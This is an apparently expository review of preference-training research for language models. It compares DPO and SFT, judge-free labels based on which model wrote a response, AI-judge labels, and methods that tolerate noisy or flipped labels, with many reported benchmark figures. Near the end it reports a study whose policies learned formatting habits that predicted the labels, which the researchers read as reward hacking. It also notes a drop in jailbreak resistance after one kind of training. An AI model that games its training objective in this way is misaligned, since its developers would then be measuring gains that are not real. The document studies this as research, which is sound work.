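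Motwani and colleagues observed a milder form of this in training. When they trained policies on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked at around 100 steps and then fell. An evaluator that applied only the training criterion would have missed the decline. For their main results, they used a frozen copy of Qwen3-4B as the training judge and measured outcomes with other evaluators, using five seeds on one of the benchmarks. On another writing benchmark, the trained policy's win rate over the base model was 69.3% according to GPT-5.2, 65.4% according to DeepSeek V3.2 and 59.2% according to Claude 4.5 Opus. In a separate comparison, three professional annotators preferred its stories 70.5% of the time. Although Claude preferred the trained policy in direct comparisons, it gave it a slightly lower rubric score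 than the base model, 40.0 against 40.8. Because the size of the gain varies this much between evaluators, any estimate of the judge's share should name both the evaluator and the control.

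## Pairs labelled by which model wrote them

Source labels need no judge, because they are assigned by which model wrote each response. Usually the larger model's response is labelled as the better one. This will be wrong on some pairs, because small models sometimes give the better answer, but it will be right on most, so source labels are much more accurate than coin flips. A policy that improves when trained on them has therefore not learned from random labels.

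Researchers labelled responses by how they were made before such labels were used as a control. In *RLCD* (2023), Yang, Klein and colleagues had a model respond to each request under two opposite instructions, one to follow a principle such as harmlessness and one to break it. They labelled the response to the first instruction as better without scoring either.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, went further and asked whether two weak models can improve a policy that is at least as good as both. They hypothesize that in some natural preference pairs, the chosen response is no better than what the policy already writes, so SFT on it does nothing or does harm. Yet preference training on the same pairs makes the policy better than the chosen responses. The hypothesis does not specify how many pairs with a quality gap behave this way.

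"The Delta Learning Hypothesis" started from UltraFeedback and removed all responses from models that people rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. SFT on the remaining chosen responses cut the average benchmark score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. The difference between the chosen and rejected responses was therefore useful for training, even though imitating the chosen ones made the model worse. The preference labels still came from a judge, GPT-4.

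### Two experiments with reversed labels

In their simplest experiment, Geng and colleagues defined quality as the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 per response before they trained it on responses with a known number of headings.

| Training | Headings per response afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on responses with 9 | 24.6 | +18.7 |
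| SFT on responses with 3 | 4.4 | −1.5 |
| SFT on responses with 2 | 2.9 | −3.0 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 | +75.2 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 | −4.8 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 3 | 6.1 | +0.2 |

Imitating responses with three headings lowered the count, while preferring three to two raised it nearly fourteenfold. The run with equal pairs shows that DPO on this kind of text doesn't change the count by itself. The reversed run lowered the count by about four fifths, to 1.1. That fall is small next to the rise, but a count can't go below zero, so averaging the two changes to find a part that doesn't depend on direction would be misleading here.

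The policy ended up turning almost every word into a heading, because it learned from the pairs that more headings were better but not how many were too many. Even when a rule favours the right direction, training a policy too far in that direction can ruin it.

The other experiment used pairs that differed in general quality. For 50,000 prompts, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote one response and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote the other. Geng and colleagues then trained the 8B model to prefer its own responses, so no chosen response was better than what it could already write. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. The average fell to 63.2 when the labels were reversed to prefer the 3B model's responses, and to 62.7 when the 8B model was instead trained with SFT on its own responses.

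Half the difference between the two DPO changes is 0.55 points, which estimates the effect of the labels' direction. Half their sum is −0.15 points, which estimates the effect of DPO regardless of direction, so there is no sign of a benefit there. Both estimates are small and come from single runs, and the forward run lost 1.3 points on the reasoning benchmark BigBenchHard. The bold-heading experiment is much stronger evidence that direction matters, though only for a feature that is easy to learn.

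### Source labels against the Tülu 3 recipe

The large test was against Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models whose preference data came from a typical AI-judge pipeline. Its developers collected 271,000 prompts and had a pool of models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, respond to them. GPT-4o scored the responses, which cost about $10,000. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the chosen response and a lower-scoring one became the rejected response. The developers then trained the Tülu-3-8B-SFT checkpoint on these pairs with DPO to produce Tülu-3-8B-DPO.

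Geng and colleagues kept the starting checkpoint and the prompts and replaced the rest. One small model wrote every chosen response, and the next smaller model in the same family wrote every rejected one. Removing duplicate prompts left 264,806 pairs per dataset. When a 3B model wrote the chosen responses, generating the data took about 6% of the original computation. They compared the results on eleven benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding, reasoning, truthfulness and instruction-following.

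| Preference data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Chosen writer's own average | Policy's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 data, judged by GPT-4o | | 63.0 |

The best judge-free dataset matched the judged one, although GPT-4o itself rated its chosen responses lower, at 3.98 out of 5 against 4.44 for Tülu 3. Training on pairs whose chosen responses came from Qwen 2.5 1.5B raised the policy's score by 2.1 points, even though that model scores 11.4 points below the policy on average.

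However, an average can hide a writer's strengths. Qwen 2.5 3B is level with the policy overall but scores 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, where the policy began at 31.2, so the policy's rise to 42.6 could be partly due to good mathematical text. Better text is less likely to explain the gain from the Llama pairs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama 3.2 3B scores 75.7 there and the policy began at 76.0, yet training raised the policy to 81.5.

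The recipe also improved another starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which rose from 50.0 to 55.0 when trained on pairs that prefer Qwen 2.5 3B's responses to Qwen 2.5 1.5B's. With its own judged preference data, it reached 54.8. The Tülu checkpoint reached 62.4 on the same Qwen pairs when trained with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model.

### The same pairs with GPT-4o's labels

The comparison with Tülu 3 changes both the responses and the labels, so it can't isolate the judge's effect. To isolate it, Geng and colleagues had the GPT-4o judge relabel the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, leaving the texts and pairing unchanged, and trained another policy on the new labels. This policy averaged 62.9, against 63.4 with source labels, so the frontier judge brought no average gain over the free labelling rule. The gains over the untrained checkpoint are 5.7 and 6.2 points, which puts the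 judge's share of the gain, measured against source labels, at about −9%.

GPT-4o agreed with the source labels on 80.5% of pairs, while coin flips would have agreed on about half. The source labels therefore carried much of the judge's information, and they trained the policy about as well as the judge did. This result doesn't show how a policy would do with labels that carry no information.

The two runs differ only on the remaining 19.5% of pairs, or about 52,000 if the rate holds across the dataset. Those pairs have no human labels, so nobody knows whether the judge or the rule was right more often. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time, so the judge's verdicts are not a reliable substitute for human labels.

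The averages also hide differences between benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the model trained on the judge's labels scored 62.4 and the one trained on the source labels scored 57.7. The model trained on the judge's labels was ahead by 0.9 on instruction-following (IFEval) and behind by 2.0 on MATH. It also did worse on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares responses and a correction penalises length. Geng and colleagues think this was due to the judge's known bias towards long responses, since the model trained on its labels wrote about 200 characters more per response.

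The judge's labels finish 0.5 points behind on the average of eleven benchmarks, but they lead by 4.3 points in total over seven of them (MMLU, PopQA, MATH, IFEval, TruthfulQA and two versions of HumanEval). They must therefore have lost about ten points in total over the other four, which include AlpacaEval 2, so a different choice of benchmarks could have put the judge ahead. Half a point is also close to the noise. *Olmo 3* evaluated each of 14 models three times, under somewhat different settings, and found standard deviations from about 0.2 points on the steadiest benchmarks to 1.5 on the least steady. Those figures don't include any variation from training.

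### When the larger model is the worse one

The size rule's accuracy depends on the task. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checks size-based labels against known answers. On agentic tasks, where a model takes several steps with tools, the labels agreed with the answers on 84.5% to 89.1% of the pairs that could be checked, compared with only 66.3% to 66.8% on reasoning tasks. Exact matching against the answer could rank the two responses in just 17.6% to 23.6% of all pairs, because in most pairs both responses were wrong. The rule's accuracy on the remaining pairs is unknown.

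In the same work, training Qwen3-8B to prefer responses from a 7B model over those from a 3B model of the same family lowered its score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a test of questions that need several facts. Both models came from ZeroSearch, which trains a model to search with a second language model standing in for the search engine. The suggested reason for the drop is that the two models had trained against different simulated search engines, at different levels of difficulty, and so differed in more than skill.

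Safety is a clearer example. Before preference training, Tülu-3-8B-SFT averaged 90.1 on three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Training it to prefer Qwen 2.5 3B's responses over the 1.5B model's cut this to 74.7. The 3B model is itself easier to jailbreak, scoring 57.6 against 71.1, so the source labels favoured the less safe model. Geng and colleagues suggest that this caused the drop, but it can't be the whole cause, because training on the judge-labelled Tülu 3 data, which used the same prompts, also lowered the score, to 79.1. Still, a developer can tell a judge to mark down unsafe responses, while labelling by size always marks the larger model's response as better, even when it is less safe.

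### How wide the gap has to be

Geng and colleagues varied the quality gap by building a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs of the seven Qwen 2.5 Instruct models, which range from 0.5B to 72B. They always labelled the larger model's response as the preferred one. To measure the gap, they had GPT-4o score 10,000 responses from each model on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-4o was not used in the training.

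The policy's performance rose with the average gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points, and then levelled off. The judged Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve. Both that dataset and the Qwen 3B over 1.5B pairs lie past the point where the curve flattens, which may be why they did equally well.

The gain does not keep growing with the gap, although the product formula from the previous section predicts that it would. One likely reason is that DPO doesn't use the size of the gap. A wider gap helps mainly by making the label more reliable, and there is less room for that improvement as accuracy nears 100%. A better judge would face the same limit, so it can add little in data with wide gaps.

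Three datasets did not fit the curve. Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B helped less than its gap predicted, probably because the chosen responses were much weaker than the policy. Qwen 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B made the policy worse than before training, and in both runs the chosen and rejected responses all became less probable. Geng and colleagues suspect that this drop does the most damage when both writers are much stronger than the policy, because training then makes good responses less likely. These pairs combine a small gap with strong rejected responses, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

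For each model that wrote chosen responses, they also compared DPO on the best of its datasets with SFT on its responses. SFT helped only when the writer was stronger than the policy, and helped more the stronger the writer was. DPO helped with every writer, but a stronger writer added little once the writer had reached the policy's level. DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model beat SFT on responses from the 72B model. The starting checkpoint had already been through SFT on strong data, which probably left less for further SFT to add.

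### Why two weak teachers can improve a stronger student

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. Each model has $d$ weights. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results, and answers yes if the total is positive. One set of weights, $\theta^*$, always gives the right answer. When each input is drawn from a bell curve, a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its weights and $\theta^*$. The model is always right at an angle of zero and does no better than chance at 90 degrees.

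A student learns from two teachers, one more accurate than the other. For each input, training pushes the student towards the stronger teacher's answer and away from the weaker teacher's. The two pushes cancel when the teachers agree, so only their disagreements change the student. On average, the student moves in the direction of the stronger teacher's weights minus the weaker teacher's (each scaled to length one). Because the stronger teacher lies closer to $\theta^*$, this direction has a component towards $\theta^*$, even if both teachers perform poorly.

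The difference also contains mistakes, and they do harm if they reinforce mistakes that the student already makes. Write $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the cosines of the angles that the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher make with $\theta^*$. The condition for improvement is

$$\kappa=(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\,e_\Delta\rangle>0$$

Here $e_0$ is the student's error, the part of its scaled weights at right angles to $\theta^*$, and $e_\Delta$ is the corresponding part of the difference between the teachers. The angle brackets measure how far $e_0$ and $e_\Delta$ point the same way. The first term, the useful signal, grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student approaches $\theta^*$. The second term is large when the stronger teacher shares more of the student's errors than the weaker teacher does. If $\kappa$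 is positive, the number of dimensions is large enough, and training uses a suitable step size and stops in time, the student's cosine very probably rises by an amount of order $\kappa^2$.

Geng and colleagues consider an 80% accurate student with two teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate. The three cosines are then 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, and the useful signal is $0.28\times0.35$, or about 0.10. The second term is typically only about 0.013, because two random directions in 2,000 dimensions are almost at right angles. It would be about 0.6, much larger than the signal, if the teachers' errors lined up perfectly with the student's. Their bound guarantees that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn pairs of such teachers would improve the student.

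The result depends on the assumption that the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's. Language models learn from overlapping data and often from each other's outputs, so they probably share many errors. The proof also uses a simpler loss than DPO, with no reference model, and requires training to stop before the teachers' errors build up. It explains how weak pairs can help a strong policy, but a developer can't use it to predict whether a given pair of language models will.

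### Reasoning models and Olmo 3

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested source labels on models that write out long chains of reasoning. They trained Nemotron-8B on mathematics problems, preferring responses from s1-7B to those from s1-3B without checking whether the answers were correct. The results were similar to those from DPO on responses from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, with verified correct answers preferred to incorrect ones. By contrast, SFT helped on the DeepSeek-R1 responses but hurt on those from s1-7B.

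When the team kept s1-3B as the writer of the rejected responses and used increasingly strong models to write the chosen ones, mathematics scores barely changed, but science and coding scores rose. The plateau that Geng and colleagues found may therefore depend on what the benchmarks cover.

Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with the reversed controls above. They sampled responses from Nemotron-4B and built pairs in all four combinations of right and wrong answers. Every combination improved Nemotron-8B on mathematics, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Preferring right to wrong did best, with a gain of 1.9 points, but preferring wrong to right still gained at least 0.8. By the half-difference estimate, direction accounts for at most about 0.55 of the 1.9 points. They conclude that much of the signal is in the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer.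 This doesn't explain why the reasoning should be better in the chosen response when its answer is wrong and the rejected answer is right. A general effect of DPO on text from a related model would also fit the results.

*Olmo 3* used delta learning in a full-scale release. For the Think models, which reason at length before answering, Qwen3 32B wrote all the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B all the rejected ones, on a pool of 200,000 prompts. The developers filtered the chosen responses by topic and for mentions of other models' identities. They did not filter the rejected ones, since an incorrect rejected response may make a useful contrast. They trained for one pass over the data and tuned the dataset's size, because stopping early mattered.

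One experiment compared DPO with SFT on the same chosen responses, using a development version of the 7B model. The average over ten benchmarks was 70.3 before either method, 64.5 after SFT, and 72.9 after DPO. SFT lowered the score on every benchmark. DPO raised the AIME 2025 mathematics score from 58.8 to 66.3 but lowered IFEval from 79.7 to 75.2. In a related comparison, reinforcement learning with checkable answers reached 74.1 when it started from the DPO model and 71.9 from the SFT model.

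This is good evidence that training on the contrast between responses works better than imitating the preferred ones. It doesn't test learning from weak data, because Qwen3 32B averages 83.2 on those benchmarks and beats the policy on all ten. The developers conjecture that SFT failed because the policy had already trained on better text. Qwen3 0.6B averages 35.1, about 48 points below the 32B model, so the size rule must be right on nearly every pair, and a judge would have few labels to correct.

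The developers left out a judge because a judged pipeline of the Tülu 3 kind needs a varied pool of models to write responses, and few open models made their reasoning available. A larger pool existed for the Instruct models, which answer directly. For these, the developers combined source-labelled pairs with judged pairs and reported that the gains were complementary. DPO on the mixture raised the 32B Instruct model's MATH score from 74.4 to 86.6 and its AlpacaEval 2 score from 42.2 to 69.7. But the judged pairs also brought in responses from other models, so their extra benefit could come from the judge's verdicts or from the greater variety of text.

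### Where a single pair of models falls short

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) examines what using a variety of models contributes. The researchers were concerned that two fixed models differ in habits as well as quality. If one model uses bullet points more often than the other, bullet points predict the label across the whole dataset, and the policy can learn to use bullet points instead of learning to write better responses.

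They measure this with a simple classifier. Let $f$ be a feature that a response either has or lacks, $p_c$ the share of the larger model's responses that have it, and $p_r$ the share for the smaller model. A classifier that sees only $f$, and guesses when both responses or neither have it, picks out the chosen response with accuracy

$$\text{Acc}_f=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bold type in 80% of responses and the smaller in 30%, bold type alone identifies the chosen response 75% of the time. More data from the same two models won't change that. Using responses from a large pool of models can, because a model that uses bold type often will sometimes have written the rejected response. Pooling doesn't help with traits that better models generally share, such as writing longer responses.

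Curci and colleagues took the prompts from a judged dataset made for OLMo 2 1B and replaced its responses, which many models had written, with new ones from a single pair of models. They labelled the larger model's response as preferred, then trained several small policies for 1,000 steps of 128 pairs each. With Qwen3 4B as the larger model and Qwen3 0.6B as the smaller, six policies' average scores on seven benchmarks changed by between −2.99 and +1.64 points. Training on the original judged data improved all six averages, by between 0.52 and 3.83 points.

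They tried four more pairs on four of the policies, and then two judge-free mixtures. One mixture drew on seven of the models already used in the single pairs. The other drew on nine models, most of them new. The team sorted these nine into three tiers by benchmark scores and always labelled the response from the higher tier as preferred.

| Policy | Judged data, many models | Single pair, mean of five | Mixture of seven, no judge | Mixture of nine, no judge |
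|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 |
| Mean | +2.54 | +0.42 | +0.65 | +1.01 |

The mixture of nine closes a little over a quarter of the gap between single pairs and judged data. That gain can't be credited to variety alone, because the mixture also has new writers and a new rule for ranking them. The rule used three benchmarks from the final evaluation, so it favoured writers that were good at the tested skills, although no test questions leaked into training. The mixture of seven is a cleaner test of variety, and its advantage over single pairs is only about 0.2 points. For Qwen1.5 4B and Mistral 7B, the best single pair beat both mixtures.

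The evidence that policies learned habits instead of quality is indirect. A classifier that saw only formatting could tell chosen from rejected responses to GSM8K questions, well for one pair of models and perfectly for another. Policies trained on data from a single pair of models also learned to rank their training pairs much more accurately than policies trained on the judged data, but did no better on benchmarks. Curci and colleagues read this as reward hacking, meaning the policy improves on the training objective without becoming more capable. But pairs with a wide and consistent difference in quality would also be easier to rank, and the new responses didn't necessarily have the same quality gap as the old ones.

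These results are compatible with the delta learning hypothesis as Geng and colleagues state it, which only requires some pairs to work. But they conflict with the broader suggestion that one pair of models can replace a judged pipeline. The conflict is sharpest for the OLMo 2 family. Geng and colleagues found that training the 7B SFT checkpoint on data from a single pair worked as well as training it on the judged data. For the 1B SFT checkpoint, Curci and colleagues found that judged data raised scores on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while five pairs, each used alone, lowered them by 0.14 points on average.

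Several differences between the studies could explain this. Curci and colleagues never tried Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B, the pair that worked best in the earlier work. In that dataset, the chosen responses averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 777. In the Qwen3 pairs, the chosen response was longer more than 81% of the time, so the policy could easily learn to write longer responses. Length can't be the only problem, because the OLMo 2 pairs had almost no length difference and did no better on the 1B checkpoint.

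The strength of the rejected response may also matter. For the 1B checkpoint, the three pairs that lowered the average all took their rejected responses from OLMo 2 1B Instruct or Gemma 2 9B. Both models score well above the checkpoint on GSM8K, so training made responses from better models less likely. The two pairs that rejected Qwen3 0.6B raised the average by 0.46 and 0.67. This fits what Geng and colleagues suspected about their own harmful pairs. It isn't a general rule, since the best single pair for Qwen2 1.5B preferred OLMo 2 32B over OLMo 2 1B, and Qwen2 1.5B is also weaker on GSM8K than the rejected model.

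Curci and colleagues often had to use lower learning rates for the single-pair data because higher ones damaged the policies, so some of the near-zero gains may come from policies that had barely changed.

Above all, Curci and colleagues changed the responses and the labels together. Their judged data had different texts, a different choice of pairs and a judge's verdicts, so the lead of about two points can't be credited to the verdicts alone. When Geng and colleagues changed only the labels, the judge's labels brought no improvement on average. Relabelling would also have weakened the link between the labels and any misleading habits in those pairs. If GPT-4o's disagreements with the size rule had nothing to do with bold type, reversing 19.5% of the labels would cut the accuracy of the bold-type classifier in the example above from 75% to about 65%. So either such habits did little harm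 in the Qwen 2.5 pairs, or the judge's labels introduced other problems that cancelled the benefit. Having a judge relabel the Qwen3 pairs, and labelling the original OLMo 2 pairs by the rank of the models that wrote them, would show how much of the two-point lead is due to the judge.

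## The same pairs with random, noisy or replaced labels

When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their Qwen pairs, they compared two sets of labels that were both mostly right. Assigning the labels at random would be a harder test, but nobody seems to have published a DPO experiment that compares random labels with an AI judge's labels on identical pairs. The closest experiments either randomise the pairs along with the labels or reverse only some of the labels.

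### Random pairs with random labels

Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) come nearest in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to summarise hospital stays without making claims that the patient's records contradict. Their judge was a verifier, an 8B medical model fine-tuned to label each claim in a summary as supported, contradicted or not addressed by the records. The policy wrote eight summaries per prompt. Each summary gained one point for every supported claim, lost three for every contradicted claim and lost half a point for every claim not addressed, with smaller adjustments for coverage and repetition. They then paired summaries that had similar numbers of claims but scores at least two points apart, which gave 1,513 pairs for DPO.

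When the verifier confidently flagged a claim as contradicted, it was right only about 29% of the time. But the chosen summaries averaged 0.5 claims labelled as contradicted, and the rejected ones averaged 4.8. A difference that large can remain even when many individual labels are wrong.

For the control, the team kept the prompts and candidate summaries, but picked two summaries at random for each prompt and randomly labelled one of them "chosen". They trained three policies on each kind of data and measured the share of contradicted claims on 120 new prompts, first with the training verifier and then with GPT-4o.

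| Policy | Contradicted, by the training verifier | Contradicted, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.7% | 11.6% |
| Random pairs, random labels | 10.3% | 10.2% |
| Verifier's pairs and labels | 1.3% | 7.4% |

From these figures, the judge's share of the improvement is 96% when measured by the training verifier and about 66% when measured by GPT-4o. The 96% is probably too high, since the policy trained on that verifier's preferences. The 66% may be too low because it treats the random run's 1.4-point gain as real. That run's results had a standard deviation of 1.1 points across seeds, so the true gain could be close to zero.

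Both shares reflect the verifier's choice of pairs as well as its labels. Only 6.4% of the random pairs had the same two summaries as the verifier's pair for that prompt. Random labels on the verifier's own pairs should do about as badly, based on the algebra of coin flips, but this experiment doesn't test that.

The shuffled-weight test in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* keeps the texts fixed, but it used weights from human preferences and a method other than DPO, so it doesn't estimate an AI judge's share of the signal.

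### Reversing up to 30% of the labels

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, took 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback and reversed a random 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels. They trained a 1.5B Qwen 2.5 model on each version with DPO, using two passes over the data and three seeds. They then used a separate reward model to compare each model's responses to 2,000 prompts with those of models trained with DPO on the unflipped labels. A win rate of 50% therefore means that the flipped labels produced an equally good model by this measure.

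| Labels flipped | DPO, fitted | DPO, observed | rDPO | cDPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0 | 50.0 | | | 53.8 | 52.8 |
| 10% | 45.9 | 45.9 | 49.4 | 43.9 | 53.7 | 53.4 |
| 20% | 41.8 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 36.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| 30% | 37.8 | 34.5 | 40.0 | 29.9 | 54.0 | 55.1 |

The last four columns are methods that try to correct for wrong labels, and RW-DPO is the one that Luo and colleagues propose. The fitted column is a rough calculation to compare with the measurements. Flipping a share $e$ of the labels removes $2e$ of the initial signal, so suppose the policy's strength falls in the same proportion. Under the Bradley-Terry model, its win rate $W$ against the clean-label policy then follows

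$$\log\frac{W}{1-W}=-2ke$$

A value of $k=0.83$ matches the results at 10% and 20% flips almost exactly. At 30%, it predicts a win rate of 37.8%, but the observed rate was 34.5%, a gap probably larger than seed noise. One plausible reason is that the policy memorised some of the wrong labels on its second pass through the data.

Another measurement suggests a steeper fall. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Gao, Alon and Metzler that a 10% increase in flips can cut the win rate by 30%. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, the first 10 points of flips cut the win rate by 8% and the last 10 cut it by 17%. Win rates depend on the opponent, so these percentages aren't directly comparable.

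A curve can be gentle even if the labels matter, because the policy can learn from the correct majority. With unlimited data, DPO would rank the responses in each pair correctly at any random flip rate below 50%, and would lose the ranking at exactly 50%. The curve could therefore be flat from 0 to 40% even if the labels accounted for the entire gain.

Luo and colleagues flipped at most 30% of the labels, so they didn't run the 50% and 100% flips that would test the labels' direction. They also compared each policy with clean-label DPO instead of the untrained model, so nobody can calculate the judge's share of the gain from their results. The fit above predicts that a policy trained on coin-flip labels would win about 30% of comparisons with the clean-label policy. If the untrained model also won about 30%, the labels would account for the whole gain. If it won much less, training would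 also be helping in some way that doesn't depend on the labels.

### Correcting labels without knowing which are wrong

The simplest corrections need only the overall flip rate. Let $L$ be the DPO loss for a pair with the label as given, and $L'$ the loss with the label reversed. The loss proposed in *Provably Robust DPO*, known as rDPO, is

$$L_{\text{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-e)\,L-e\,L'}{1-2e}$$

A wrong label swaps $L$ and $L'$. Since this happens with probability $e$, the terms for the wrong direction cancel on average, leaving the clean loss. The calculation doesn't identify which labels are wrong. At a 30% flip rate, the formula becomes $1.75L-0.75L'$, which pushes the model harder toward every label, right or wrong. Across many similar pairs, the extra push from the correct labels offsets the effect of the wrong ones.

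Conservative DPO (cDPO) uses $(1-e)L+eL'$ instead, which treats every label as slightly uncertain. Xu and colleagues compare how strongly each loss pushes the policy toward a pair's label. If the policy gives probability $p$ to the label being right, the strength is $1-p$ for DPO, $1-p-e$ for cDPO and $1-p+e/(1-2e)$ for rDPO. At the start of training $p=0.5$, so with 30% flips the strengths are 0.5, 0.2 and 1.25. Random flips cancel 60% of each on average, leaving 0.2, 0.08 and 0.5. So rDPO restores the 0.5 that DPO would have with clean labels, while cDPO further weakens a push that the flips already reduce. This may be why cDPO did worse than uncorrected DPO in the table. rDPO recovered only 5.5 of the 15.5 points lost at 30% flips, because its stronger push also amplifies the noise.

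RW-DPO tries to find the suspicious labels. A policy trained on mostly correct labels learns what the chosen responses have in common. If it then ranks a pair firmly against its label, that label is more likely than most to be wrong. Luo and colleagues give each label a reliability weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and model the probability of seeing that label as

$$w\,p+(1-w)(1-p)$$

With $w=1$ this is ordinary DPO. With $w=0.5$ the pair has no effect on training, and with $w=0$ the method treats the label as reversed. A penalty for lowering the weights keeps most of them at exactly 1.

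Training begins with ordinary DPO. The method then measures how far the policy agrees or disagrees with each label, in units of the typical spread across all pairs. A label keeps its full weight if the policy agrees with it or contradicts it by less than 0.85 units. If the policy contradicts it by 2 units, the first update lowers its weight to about 0.66. The policy then trains with the new weights, and the two steps alternate. In the language-model runs the weights stayed above 0.5, so the method reduced the influence of suspect labels but never reversed them.

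Any such method has limited accuracy. Even if someone knew the true margin $d$ of a pair and thought beforehand that its one label was equally likely to be flipped or not, their best guess about whether it was flipped would be wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, where $e$ here is the base of natural logarithms. That is 27% for a margin of 1 and 3% for a margin of 3.5. Identifying every flipped label among 20,000 pairs would require a margin of roughly 10 on every pair. Flips on near-ties are therefore almost undetectable, but they also do the least harm.

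In simulations with a linear model, where only clear-cut pairs had flipped labels, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flips and 0.8% of the correct labels. With the language model, it flagged 30% to 31% of the flips, along with 11% to 13% of the correct labels.

It is doubtful that RW-DPO holds its win rate mainly by finding flipped labels. PLC-DPO, an earlier method that also uses the policy's margins to judge labels, did just as well. Yet when Luo and colleagues examined its corrections on the final model, the share that fell on flipped pairs matched the flip rate (10%, 20% or 30%), exactly as it would if the corrections were random. The corrections may have been better targeted earlier in training. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels had been deliberately flipped, so part of their advantage must come from something else. They may prevent overfitting or correct errors already present in UltraFeedback.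 *PLC-DPO* (2026) measures how well its scores pick out deliberately flipped labels, but warns that this isn't the accuracy of its corrections, because the other pairs may contain natural mistakes.

In the simulations, the corrections mainly restored the strength of the learned preferences and barely changed their direction. With 10% to 40% of labels flipped at random, the average relative error in the learned preferences was 0.63 for DPO and 0.38 for RW-DPO, against 0.16 with perfect labels. The angle between the learned and true preferences was 0.38 for DPO, rDPO and RW-DPO, against 0.15 with perfect labels.

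RW-DPO also couldn't work if most labels were wrong. Reversing every label and replacing every $w$ with $1-w$ leaves the probability of the data unchanged, so that probability alone can't distinguish a reliable dataset from a reversed one. RW-DPO resolves this by starting from a policy trained as if the labels were correct. If most of those labels were wrong, the method would treat the correct ones as suspicious.

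### Noisy judgements about the size of a preference

Noise tests on a different kind of label can look like evidence about ordinary preference labels. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, ask an annotator to compare two preference pairs and say which has the larger margin. For example, the annotator might decide that A beats B by more than C beats D. Training then tries to give the stronger pair a larger margin than the weaker one:

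$$-\log\sigma\big(m_s-\text{clip}(m_w)\big)$$

Here $m_s$ is the policy's margin on the stronger pair and $m_w$ is its margin on the weaker one. The method clips $m_w$ between zero and a fixed maximum and treats it as a constant, so the gradient flows only through $m_s$. The update always raises the stronger pair's chosen response relative to its rejected one. A random error in annotating which pair is stronger changes which pair is updated and how large a margin training aims for, but not which response is labeled better. Flipping half of these annotations would leave every ordinary preference label intact. Robustness to this noise therefore doesn't show that DPO can learn from random preference labels.

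Results from the method do show that a judge can supply more than which response is better. Chittepu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback, deriving the margin comparisons from the dataset's scores. The policy beat one trained with plain DPO 62.4% of the time, as scored by the reward model UltraRM, though it predicted the test labels with almost the same accuracy (71.1% against 71.2% for plain DPO). When GPT-4.1-mini judged the margins on a smaller set of 5,000 pairs, the win rate was 62.2%. UltraRM was itself trained on UltraFeedback, so it may favour the same features as the training labels.

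### When the errors follow a pattern

Random flips are mild errors because they tend to average out. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares them with flips that depend on response length. It trains Pythia-2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data and measures how often the policy ranks pairs correctly. Accuracy started at 63.3% in both cases and fell to 57.0% at the highest rate of random flips. With length-dependent flips, it dropped to 51.7% at the next flip rate, barely better than guessing. Dr. DPO, a variant designed to resist noise, started at 66.2% and fell to 58.8% under random flips, but it ended at 44.9% under length-dependent flips, which is worse than chance. A judge biased toward long answers makes length-dependent errors, so random-flip curves probably understate the harm from its mistakes.

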